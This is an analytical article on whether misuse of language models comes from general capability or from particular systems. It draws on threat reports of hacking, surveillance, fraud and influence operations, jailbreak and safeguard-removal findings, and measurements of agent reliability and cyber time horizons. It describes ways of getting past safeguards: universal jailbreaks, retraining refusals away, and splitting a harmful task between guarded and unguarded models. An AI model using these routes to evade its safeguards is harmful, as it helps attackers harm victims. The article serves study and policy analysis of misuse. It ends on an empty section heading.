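# Whether language model misuse comes from general capability or from particular systems

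## What it means for misuse to be inherent or specific to a system

Misuse of a language model is a person's deliberate use of it to harm others, which excludes accidents and harm that a model causes without anyone intending it. Language models are programs trained on very large collections of text to produce text and computer code on request. People use them mostly for ordinary work, but some have used them for fraud, propaganda, surveillance and breaking into computer networks. Misuse is inherent if it comes from general competence, so that any model good enough to be useful is also good enough to abuse, and specific to a system if it depends on how one company trained, guarded and sold one product. Both terms, however, can mean several different things.

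A software vendor might email an employee that a project deadline is close and ask her to follow a link, hoping to sell her something. A criminal might send the same email as phishing, a kind of fraud in which a message leads its reader to a fake page or an infected attachment. *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, builds an argument on this case. In small tests, they had found that language models can use public information to write persuasive phishing emails tailored to one person. Yet the text of such an email contains nothing malicious. The malicious content is on the linked page, which the criminal has no reason to show the model.

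The case has four parts. The model is the trained network, which turns the request into text. The system is the model together with its instructions, tools, filters, monitoring and terms of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, since ChatGPT combines several models with a chat window, web access and content processing. A safeguard is anything added to stop harmful use. The user supplies the purpose and, in the fraudulent version, the fake page. If the user is the criminal instead of the vendor, the model, the system and the safeguards stay the same.

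### Where abilities and refusals come from

A model gets most of its breadth from pre-training, in which developers train a network to predict text (and often images or audio) across a huge, varied collection. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model, which later stages of training build on. According to *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a base model typically has broad knowledge and substantial general capability but is not yet fit for following instructions or interacting safely. Skills missing at this point are hard to add. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes a model that was pre-trained only on error-free mathematics solutions and did not learn to correct errors. Further training failed to teach it this skill unless that training lasted about as long as pre-training itself. However, the *International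 AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025 gains in capability have come increasingly from later training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

Those gains tend to arrive together, and "general ability" means the competence that raises a model's scores on many unrelated tests at once. The research group Epoch AI compared scores across benchmarks, or standard tests, and found a median correlation of 0.90 between a single benchmark and its overall capability index. That figure is inflated because the index includes each benchmark. Epoch AI's separate analysis, *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, found that one large component accounted for most of the pattern in scores. A second component was only borderline significant, and the analyst first described it as "good at agentic tasks, but bad at vision". So a model that writes better marketing copy than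 its predecessor will probably also be better at answering chemistry questions and finding bugs, though a small part of the pattern varies from model to model.

Refusals come from post-training, the stage after pre-training. Developers show the model examples of good answers, or reward the answers that human raters prefer and penalise the others. They also write jailbreaks, inputs that make a model answer requests it has learned to refuse, and train the model to withstand them. This training need not erase what the model learned earlier. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training can change how a model processes a question without removing the knowledge needed to answer it. A model that refuses a request may therefore still be able to fulfil it. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts refusals separately from "capability limitations",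 answers in which the model reports that it lacks the tools or access for a job. Some of those answers still indicated how a person could do the job.

Other safeguards sit outside the model. Companies filter inputs and outputs, restrict the tools a model can use, monitor accounts and ban some users. Someone reviewing an account has information that the model lacked when it answered. A single request for an email about a deadline is unremarkable, but the reviewer may see several hundred such requests aimed at strangers in different firms, which is evidence of phishing. In the AI Snake Oil essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that detecting misuse afterwards is far easier than building safety into a model. They also argue that the best defences against phishing are further downstream, in email scanners and blacklists of web addresses, which work equally well on emails written by people. Companies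 lose most of these controls with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The person running the model can switch off the filters, and no company monitors how they use it.

### Three senses of "inherent"

A harmful ability may be inherent because it is *shared* by every model above a certain level of general ability. It may be *inseparable*, meaning that nobody can remove it without also losing legitimate uses. Or the misuse may be *replaceable*, meaning that a user blocked by one system gets about the same result elsewhere.

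The deadline email is an inherent misuse in all three ways. Any competent model can write it, and a model that refused would also have to refuse a lot of office correspondence. If one company turns a user away, he can go to another or write the email himself.

Most other cases are more mixed, and inseparability in particular comes in degrees. Narayanan and Kapoor allow that some content is objectionable however it is used, most clearly sexual imagery of children, and that developers can train models to refuse to produce it without losing anything of value. They first put sexual images of adults made without consent in the same class, but removed them after a reader pointed out that a model cannot tell whether the person depicted has consented, so it can only reliably refuse such images by refusing all nudity. They added that many developers refuse all nudity anyway and that this is a reasonable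 tradeoff. Anderljung and Hazell, in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023), call the general problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. They expect restrictions on capabilities to become easier to justify as the possible harm grows and as the restrictions become better targeted.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, objected that blanket statements for or against safeguards in the model are unhelpful, because some interventions belong there and others belong in the system or in the setting where people use it. The two positions are closer than their titles suggest, since both allow the model a role. They differ mainly on how often the request itself reveals the harm. This may happen more often now than in 2024, because an agent, meaning a model that takes many actions in a row with tools and little human direction, might both write the email and build the page behind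 the link. The malicious part would then be visible to the model, unless a careful criminal kept the two tasks separate.

One sense can hold while another fails. Suppose a company trains the first model that can find a certain kind of flaw in software, and every later model of equal general ability can find it too. The ability is shared in the sense above. But at first, a user whom the company blocks has no other model to use, so the misuse is not replaceable. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time defenders have to prepare before an ability becomes cheap and widely available.

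The opposite combination also occurs. In October 2026, AISI reported on open-weight models of proteins (biological relatives of language models) whose developers had filtered the pre-training data. The filtering was effective and selective, though not necessarily durable against further training. The harmful ability in such a model is therefore at least partly separable from the useful ones. But the misuse is still replaceable if somebody else publishes an equally good model without the filtering.

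The claim that capable models share an ability can be tested only if the required level of general capability is set beforehand, using tests unrelated to the harm. Otherwise, anyone can dismiss a counterexample by saying that the model was not capable enough.

### What can be specific to a system

"Specific" also has more than one meaning. It can refer to training choices, such as which data the developer filtered out, which skills it rewarded and which requests it taught the model to refuse. These choices affect both what a model can do and what it will do. "Specific" can also refer to filters on a model's inputs and outputs, which affect only what it will do. A company can add or change these filters without changing the model.

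Product features can increase what a model can do. A model's scaffold is the software around it that gives it tools, memory and a way to divide up work, and two products built on the same model can differ a good deal because of their scaffolds. AISI spent two weeks improving the instructions, tools and structure around one leading model and raised its score on a set of cybersecurity tasks by nearly 10 percentage points without changing the model.

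Systems also differ in their terms of access. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a range from models that only the company can use, through chat applications, programming interfaces and interfaces that let customers train the model further, to models that anyone can download for free. Terms of access also include price, identity checks and the threat of a ban. They can undo other safeguards, since a customer who can retrain a model may be able to train away its refusals.

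A news story that a criminal used a particular chatbot is very little evidence of whether the misuse came from general capability or from that system. The chatbot may have had a weak filter or an unusually good scaffold, or the criminal may already have been paying for it.

### Three tests

An *equal-ability comparison* takes two systems with about the same ability but different safeguards. It helps show whether the ability is shared and whether misuse depends on ability or on safeguards. Ability is hard to measure separately because refusals can hide it, and companies usually keep the versions without safeguards private. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) worked around this in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* by using about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions that test knowledge relevant to weapons but are mild enough that the systems almost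 never refused them. They treated the scores as a lower bound on dangerous ability. They then had a model rewrite the questions as open requests, kept the 39 that a filter classed as unsafe, and measured how often each system complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, both from 2024, each answered 70 to 75% of the chemistry questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the unsafe requests and o1 with 10 to 15%. The sample of 39 requests is small and covers only one field, and the systems are now old, but the design suits the test because it compares how often two systems with similar knowledge comply with unsafe requests.

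Counts of real incidents are a poor substitute for such a measurement. A popular system will be misused more often than an obscure one with identical safeguards, and a company that monitors its users closely will find, and may publish, more cases than one that does not.

A *removal test* takes out one ability or safeguard and checks what else changes. Removing an ability tests whether it can be separated from the model's legitimate uses. If the model gets worse at legitimate work, the ability was inseparable, at least by the method used. Removing a safeguard tests whether the model's refusals were tied to its knowledge. Bowen and colleagues removed safeguards from Llama 3, Meta's family of open-weight models, by retraining versions to be helpful whatever the request. These versions refused much less but kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions. Apparent success in removing an ability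 needs more suspicion, because a method can suppress an ability without deleting it, and later training can then restore it.

The *replacement test* measures a system's replaceability, meaning whether a user blocked on it achieves the same result on another. The outcome depends on what the system is compared with. "Uplift" means how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available, which may include a search engine, an accomplice or a rival chatbot. AISI found that non-experts who used leading models to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as those who had only the internet. This is a large uplift over the internet, but the study would need another group using a different model to show what blocking any one of those models would achieve.

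Results of this kind also go out of date. In their 2024 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor reported, from joint work with others, that open models added little risk beyond existing tools in the automated discovery of software flaws, but substantial risk in the creation of sexual images without consent. The finding about software flaws predates the models of April 2026, in which AISI saw some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began, so it is weak evidence about the risk from an open-weight model of similar strength.

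### Ability times compliance

A simple model ties ability and safeguards together. Let ability be the share of harmful tasks that a system completes when it does not refuse, and let the compliance rate be the share of harmful requests that it carries out instead of refusing. For a single attempt:

success = ability × compliance rate

The numbers in this table are invented.

| System | Ability | Compliance rate | Success |
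|---|---|---|---|
| Able and guarded | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Weaker and unguarded | 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.285 |
| Able, with its safeguards gone | 0.8 | 0.95 | 0.76 |

On these figures, the weaker system is about seven times as useful to a criminal as the abler one. The abler system would have to comply with roughly 36% of harmful requests to be equally useful. A criminal with access to both will pick the weaker, so cutting the abler system's compliance rate from 0.05 to 0.01 does nothing to stop him. The bottom row shows how useful the abler system is once a criminal gets past its safeguards, and that usefulness grows with every improvement in the underlying model. This scenario is realistic. AISI reported in its account of testing up to late 2025 that it had found a universal jailbreak, one that works across many malicious requests, for every system it had tested, with accuracy close to that of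 a similarly capable unguarded model.

The model is wrong in several places. One is the deadline email, which any system, with or without safeguards, will almost always write because the request does not look harmful. A compliance rate measured on openly dangerous requests therefore does not apply here, and the criminal does best with the most capable system he can get.

The compliance rate for a single request can also understate or overstate what a persistent user achieves. If refusals were independent, ten attempts at a compliance rate of 0.05 would get through at least once about 40% of the time, and success on the guarded system would rise from 0.04 to about 0.32. Success on the unguarded system could not rise above 0.3, the limit of its ability. But real refusals are not independent, and a company that bans accounts after a few suspicious requests limits the number of attempts.

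The most serious fault is the assumption that ability and compliance must come from the same system. A user can give the difficult but harmless-looking parts of a task to a capable, guarded system and the openly harmful parts to a weak, unguarded one. The user may then succeed more often than either row of the table would predict.

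## Which capabilities appear in documented misuse

Most public evidence of misuse comes from threat reports, in which AI companies describe operations they found on their own services and shut down. In a typical case study, investigators give their view of who ran the operation, what they asked the model to do and how far they got.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers December 2025 to August 2026. It describes six hacking groups, nine influence operations, ten surveillance operations, six weapons-related projects, five biological research projects and one network of fraudulent dating apps. It also describes distillation, in which seven Chinese AI laboratories covertly collected answers from Anthropic's Claude models to train their own models. Anthropic adds that OpenAI and Google have reported similar copying.

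Distillation and the biology cases fit the definition of misuse poorly. A laboratory that copies Claude takes a company's work but does not use the model against a victim. The biologists were working scientists studying viruses and toxins, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm.

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published threat reports since February 2024. By the time it published *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025), it had reported more than 40 networks of accounts. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers scams and influence operations, and its *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of accounts that probably came from China.

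### The cases by ability

The table sorts some of these cases by the ability each relied on most. This takes some judgement, because nearly every operation used more than one.

| Main ability | Operation | What the model did | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and acting | Russian-linked espionage, mainly in Ukraine and Europe | Carried out parts of intrusions under a person's direction | Anthropic, 2026 |
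| Planning and acting | Data theft and extortion by suspected ShinyHunters affiliates | Explored victims' systems and collected data | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Planning and acting | One activist's attacks on European political parties and media | Managed other agents across 42 targets | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Planning and acting | Espionage by a Chinese-speaking group | Searched security products for unknown flaws, often unattended | Anthropic, 2026 |
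| Coding | Phone surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service | Designed and wrote the software | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Coding | Guided rockets in northern Yemen | Wrote guidance and control software | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Coding | Drone swarm by Russian freelancers | Wrote and tested coordination software | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Coding | Malware by a Russian-speaking developer | Wrote and debugged components | OpenAI, 2025 |
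| Coding | Malware by Korean-language operators | Wrote and debugged scripts | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Persuading | Network of more than 20 dating apps | Chatted with users as invented people | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Persuading | Fake dating agency aimed at Indonesian men | Wrote advertisements and manipulative messages | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Rewording and translating | Recruitment of informants on Uyghurs in Syria | Drafted and translated messages in Syrian Arabic | Anthropic, 2026 |
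| Rewording and translating | About 70 fake news sites | Rewrote real articles with a political slant | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Rewording and translating | Phishing by Chinese-language operators | Drafted emails in several languages and adjusted their tone | OpenAI, 2025 |
| Rewording and translating | Fake law firms targeting fraud victims | Mostly translated messages to and from victims | OpenAI, 2026 |
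| Rewording and translating | Comments on American data centres and tariffs | Wrote short posts in bulk | OpenAI, 2026 |
| Analysing data | Chinese intelligence desk for religious affairs | Compiled files on clergy and believers | Anthropic, 2026 |
| Analysing data | Iranian domestic monitoring unit | Analysed 155,216 tweets to pick out 39 accounts | Anthropic, 2026 |

The two analysis cases used material that people had gathered from social media and other sources. Stolen data appears mostly in the intrusion cases. The Russian-linked group, for instance, had Claude extract and organise hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data, and the activist built a search engine that combined data he had stolen himself with tens of millions of records from earlier breaches.

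Coding, persuading and rewording keep appearing in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's reports. In August 2026, TechRadar reported in *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* that another set of Cambodian accounts had used ChatGPT for romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police scams. The two companies train their models separately and write their own filters. If the cause were a flaw in one company's training or filters, the same uses should not appear so regularly at the other.

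Analysis also recurs in the misuse OpenAI documented, though in a simpler form. The fake dating agency had ChatGPT write daily reports on each victim's status, estimating how much money the scammers could still extract.

Planning and acting is the exception. In OpenAI's intrusion cases of October 2025, people asked for code and text and apparently used them elsewhere. In many of Anthropic's cases, Claude itself ran commands on victims' systems. This could reflect a difference between products, because many of the attackers in Anthropic's cases used Claude Code, a programming tool that lets Claude execute commands. However, several of the 2026 operations used publicly available attack frameworks, or derivatives of them, which provide much of the same scaffold. Claude Code is therefore a less likely cause, but the reports include no test of another model in the same framework.

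The recurrence of the same abilities across the two companies is somewhat weaker evidence than the number of cases suggests. Some actors appear in both companies' reports, so counting reports counts them twice. OpenAI found a link between an influence operation that Anthropic had exposed and one that OpenAI had banned the year before, and a tip from OpenAI about a repeat offender led Anthropic to a Kenyan campaign. Both companies also sell leading models, so an ability that recurs between them is probably shared among leading models but might be missing from weaker ones.

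A few cases also involve other models. The surveillance platform in Mali ran entirely on the customer's premises, where a locally installed model wrote files on the owners of phone numbers. The consultant who built the platform used Claude for the engineering. This split would make sense if summarising records needs a less capable model than designing a national interception system, though one consultant's choice is weak evidence of that. In the dating apps, a small model from another company suggested short replies for paid human workers to send, while Claude held the longer conversations.

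### How common each use is

Case studies cannot show how common each kind of misuse is. A better source for hacking is *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared a summary of each account's activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and recorded 13,873 observations.

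| Use of the model | Share of the 832 accounts |
|---|---|
| Writing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9% |
| Moving between machines inside a victim's network | 6.5% |

Most of these people wanted help with programming. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move through a network after breaking in, the kind of work that dominates the September 2026 case studies.

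Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the person's intent, skill and evasiveness, up to 35 for how much the model and its interface could contribute, and up to 30 for actual or potential impact. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

That is a steep rise, but the underlying activity changed much less. The median account used the model for 16 techniques in both halves. Finding user accounts inside a network became 8.9% more common and phishing 8.6% less common. The rise may be steep because many accounts were just below the threshold for medium risk, so a small shift moved them over it. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They also report that more people, including those with low or moderate skill, are asking for help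 inside live networks, which is consistent with the changes in technique. The figures support a drift towards more dangerous uses, but its size is uncertain.

### The dispute over uplift

OpenAI and Anthropic draw different conclusions about how much AI helps attackers. Announcing OpenAI's October 2025 findings in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, Nimmo, Bumanglag and colleagues (2025) wrote that threat actors "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" but do not gain new offensive capabilities. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individuals.

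Part of the disagreement is over what counts as uplift. OpenAI asked whether its models gave attackers anything they could not have found in public sources. Anthropic asked how much AI added to the speed, scale and depth of an operation. One person using familiar methods to run a campaign that would once have needed a team would get no uplift by OpenAI's standard but a lot by Anthropic's. The companies nearly agree on OpenAI's question, since Anthropic found no operation that depended on an entirely novel technique. The Chinese-speaking group did find previously unknown flaws in security software, but attackers have always looked for such flaws.

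The eleven months between the two statements probably also explain some of the difference, since models improved and the 832 accounts shifted towards riskier work. But timing cannot explain all of it, because the two companies were already describing very different attacks in late 2025. In November, a month after OpenAI's report, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which Claude had done most of the tactical work. OpenAI's February and June 2026 reports contain no comparable intrusions, so they do little to update its earlier conclusion.

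Claude may have been the better hacking tool, but nobody has tested this by giving the same attackers both companies' models. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, and the cases ran on the less capable Haiku, Sonnet and Opus families. The choice of product doesn't seem decisive either. About 80% of the 832 accounts used Claude Code, but Guru and colleagues found statistically indistinguishable risk profiles among people who used only the chat window, only the programming interface or only coding tools, even though their score adds points for programming interfaces and coding tools.

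The choice of cases explains more of the dispute. Anthropic states that its September examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel cases. The typical account among the 832 it banned looks much more like those in OpenAI's October 2025 report, with someone asking for help to write malware or hide it. The selection of cases and the two meanings of uplift probably account for most of the dispute, and the passage of time for some of the rest.

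Anthropic's claim also combines the replacement of labour with the replacement of skill. The evidence on labour is good. A Chinese intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts is now a single office, which produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. In Mali, one subscriber used Claude for most of the engineering on a system that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards.

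The evidence on skill is patchier. The people in the weapons development cases already had expertise and hardware. Two members of the Chinese-speaking espionage group were studying at a school of computer engineering, and one had been an intern at a security company. The Russian-speaking malware developer described by OpenAI sent many prompts that required deep knowledge of Windows. In the clearest example of a missing skill, the person recruiting informants in Syria spoke no Arabic but kept up conversations in the local dialect for days.

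*What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that, among the 832 accounts, the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. This seems to support the broader claim, and Anthropic takes it as a sign that AI now performs technical work for people who could not do it themselves. But the figures count techniques for which somebody used the model, whether or not the attempt worked on a victim. Claude also graded each person's skill from prompts and tool use, which must be difficult when the model is doing much of the work.

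Doing the work faster does not guarantee success. The group in Yemen ran a guided rocket test that appears to have failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The activist got into at least 14 of his 42 targets, a serious result for one person. Most of the influence material in Anthropic's cases attracted little or no genuine engagement. OpenAI saw posts from the same batch get anywhere from almost no views to tens of thousands, and thought the posting account's popularity mattered more than the use of AI. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) again describes an elaborate operation with relatively small audiences.

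In some operations people still did much of the work. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes a Russian-run research centre in Latin America whose operators used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. But Antoniuk (2026) noted in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be original research by local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Anthropic also found that a person had directed every step in several of its most serious hacking cases.

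### What case reports cannot show

Each company sees only how its own service is used. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out in *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) that sophisticated attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, and concludes that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do. A company can also miss misuse of its own service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists detection tools, an enforcement team, intelligence partners and public sources as ways of finding misuse, but a careful user who triggers no alarm and attracts no outside attention will not be counted.

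Companies then choose which cases to publish. Anthropic described nine influence operations and one fraud network, but these counts don't measure how common propaganda is relative to fraud. The 832 accounts Guru and colleagues studied include only those with enough detail to classify, so people who misused Claude briefly or clumsily are probably underrepresented.

There is also little information about legitimate use to compare the cases with. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to commit them. Both groups use the same ability, but the harm depends on how many people each scam reaches.

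The companies also cannot easily follow an operation once it leaves their service. The fake dating agency's messages suggested it dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day. OpenAI could not verify either claim, and scammers have reasons to exaggerate when they report to their bosses.

The most serious obstacle to measuring uplift is the lack of a comparison group. When Anthropic's investigators write that a campaign would previously have needed a team, they are making an informed guess. Events occasionally allow a rough comparison. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, and the model refused. The user later asked it to edit status reports, which suggested that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. The refusal apparently did not prevent the campaign, but it may have made it slower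 or less effective, and one case is not enough to establish whether it did.

A controlled study can measure the difference directly, as AISI did with its virus protocols. Model users had 4.7 times the odds of success that internet users had (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Even the low end is a substantial effect, but the interval is wide, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain.

Odds are successes divided by failures, so 4.7 times the odds does not mean 4.7 times as many successes. If, hypothetically, 10% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would be 0.1/0.9, or about 0.11. Multiplying by 4.7 gives the model group odds of about 0.52, or a success rate of 34%. The ends of the interval would give 24% and 47%. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the model group's rate would be about 82%.

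OpenAI judges uplift by whether its models give attackers capabilities beyond what public resources offer, and it found no evidence that they did. But AISI's comparison group had those public resources and did much worse than the people with models. Beginners struggle to find the right information, discard the wrong information and assemble the rest into a workable plan, even when every piece is online, so a model can give them substantial uplift without revealing anything new.

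The figure does not apply to hacking, or to people who already know the field. AISI measured whether non-experts could write a protocol, which is very different from carrying one out in a laboratory. A trained user may gain much less. Anthropic's cases include an avian influenza researcher who exchanged thousands of messages with two of the company's weakest models and, in Anthropic's judgment, received mainly clerical help.

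## Carrying out long tasks in many steps

The 2026 intrusions depended heavily on agents that worked through a job for hours with little direction. Anthropic writes that in most of the hacking operations it described, AI carried out the attack directly or coordinated other agents that did.

### How an agent works

An agent works in a loop. Suppose someone asks it to book a flight to Lisbon that arrives before noon, allows a suitcase and costs under £200. The model first writes a list of subgoals: find flights, check the baggage rules, look for discounts, pay. It then outputs a request to a search tool. The scaffold runs the search and adds the results to the text the model reads before its next output. If the cheapest fare excludes luggage, the model revises the list and searches again. The loop ends when the booking goes through or the agent reaches its usage limit.

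To book travel for a wedding party of thirty, a lead agent could assign each guest's journey to a separate sub-agent, which runs its own loop and returns only the finished booking. The scaffold may also save notes in a file, since a long job can produce more text than a model can process at once.

The loop works the same way for any goal. In AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, the institute's engineers used leading models to look for faulty settings in their own research platform. An intruder would want to find the same faults and could use an agent in much the same way.

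The loop needs both planning (deciding what steps to take and in what order) and execution (carrying them out correctly). *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested execution alone by giving models the plan and all the information they needed. Each model received a list of common words, each paired with a number. Then, on each turn, it received one of the words and had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best of them, an open-weight model called Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model can therefore fail at a long task even when it can do each step.

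### Why small gains open up long tasks

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, and the steps are independent, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *p*ⁿ. It completes a 20-step task 12% of the time at 90% reliability per step, and 82% of the time at 99%. Its chance of success falls to one half at ln(0.5)/ln(*p*) steps.

| Reliability per step | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps | Steps at which success falls to 50% |
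|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 0.003% | about 7 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | about 69 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | about 693 |

Cutting a model's error rate per step by a factor of ten lets it complete tasks about ten times longer. If a company reduces errors from 1% to 0.1% to build a better office assistant, the assistant's answers to short questions will hardly change, but jobs of several hundred steps will become feasible. These include legitimate jobs, such as moving a firm's database, and harmful ones, such as stealing it.

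The formula assumes that all steps are equally reliable, that one mistake does not make another more likely, and that any mistake ruins the task. Real agents violate all three assumptions, and some of these violations make long tasks harder while others make them easier.

A model's earlier mistakes can make it more likely to make new ones. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to vary the share of errors, and the model's accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reason at length before answering did not. The reasoning models could also execute many more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 managed more than 2,100, and the next best, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

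Task length itself can also reduce accuracy. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models the same problems at two lengths and compared the steps that both versions shared. In all four experiments, accuracy on these early steps was lower when the whole task was twice as long. The longer lists in the prompt appeared to be the largest cause. Reliability measured on short tasks may therefore overstate reliability on long ones.

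Error correction can greatly raise an agent's success rate on long tasks. Suppose an agent fails at 10% of its steps, but detects 90% of those failures and retries each detected one once. Its reliability per step is then 0.9 + (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9) = 0.981, and its success rate over 20 steps rises from 12% to 68%, even though its first attempts are no better than before.

Models seem to have become better at correcting themselves. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the research non-profit METR compared failed runs by an old version of GPT-4 and a later model, and reported that the later model was much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that had not worked. Hacking gives an agent many chances to do this, because the agent can often tell whether a step worked, such as whether a stolen password opened an account. However, an attacker cannot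 retry a step that alerts the victim's security team.

A scaffold can also correct errors that the model would miss. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs between pegs. A model with a 1% error rate per move would typically fail after about 100 moves. The scaffold split the puzzle into tiny subtasks, had several agents work on each independently, and chose the answer by vote. The system made more than a million moves without an error. The puzzle suits this method unusually well because its rules are fixed and each move has a right answer. An attacker in an unfamiliar network cannot divide the work so neatly in advance.

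Researchers disagree about whether the constant-error model describes real agents. Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes measured by how long a person would need. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and it would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. METR had found a larger gap, with the 80% tasks four to six times shorter than the 50% tasks. Ord later concluded that agents probably become less likely to fail as a task goes on. Zhao shows that the data cannot establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant failure rate, can produce the same curve.

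High reliability matters less for some kinds of misuse than this debate might suggest. A company that lets an agent manage its payroll needs it to succeed nearly every time, but a criminal with hundreds of possible victims can profit from an agent that succeeds one time in ten, as long as the failures do him little harm.

### How quickly cyber tasks have grown

Researchers usually measure a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task it completes 80% of the time, and its 50% horizon is the length it completes half the time.

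In December 2025, AISI reported that the 50% horizon on its cyber tasks had risen from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025, doubling roughly every eight months. Its estimate for the 80% horizon was also eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimated that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, the horizon becomes nearly six times as long in a year, compared with nearly three times at the earlier rate.

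Two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did substantially better than even the faster trend predicted. AISI could not measure precisely how much better, because the models succeeded at almost all of its longest tasks. Only six tasks in the set would take an expert eight hours or more.

These estimates also depend on how much computing the tester allows. AISI had limited each attempt to 2.5 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million lifted the 80% horizon of the leading models from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours and made the trend over the previous year about 60% steeper. Earlier models gained little from a higher limit because, as AISI explained in March 2026, they lost track of their work, planned poorly over long periods and could not recover from failures.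 With newer models, an attacker who can spend more on computing gets a more capable agent from the same model.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that an agent attacks machine by machine. One of them, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, and a later version succeeded in six of ten attempts. AISI then built harder ranges, including Zero Energy, which has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved it in every completed run and that the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), the fastest of GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 runs took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50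 in computing.

This is strong evidence that the newest models can carry out a long attack reliably, but the conditions were favourable. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9 notes that no security team was watching the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. In June 2026, *AgentCyberRange* (2026) had found that leading systems varied greatly from run to run, struggled with long chains of actions after breaking in, and left warning signs when the network had defences. The Zero Energy results supersede its findings on consistency and long chains, but they do not show whether defenders would catch the agent. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) argues that tests now need active defenders because simpler settings have become too easy for the models.

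Cyber horizons have grown at about the same rate as horizons for ordinary software work. METR (2026) found that the software horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. AISI calculates from METR's results that it has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's figure of 4.7 months for cyber tasks. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* separately estimates a cyber doubling time of about five months.

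Similar rates of improvement would be expected if hacking skill came mostly from general software skill, but they do not prove it. Two abilities can improve at similar rates for different reasons, such as companies training hard for both. Hacking tasks also consist partly of programming, so some similarity is unavoidable.

### Three espionage campaigns

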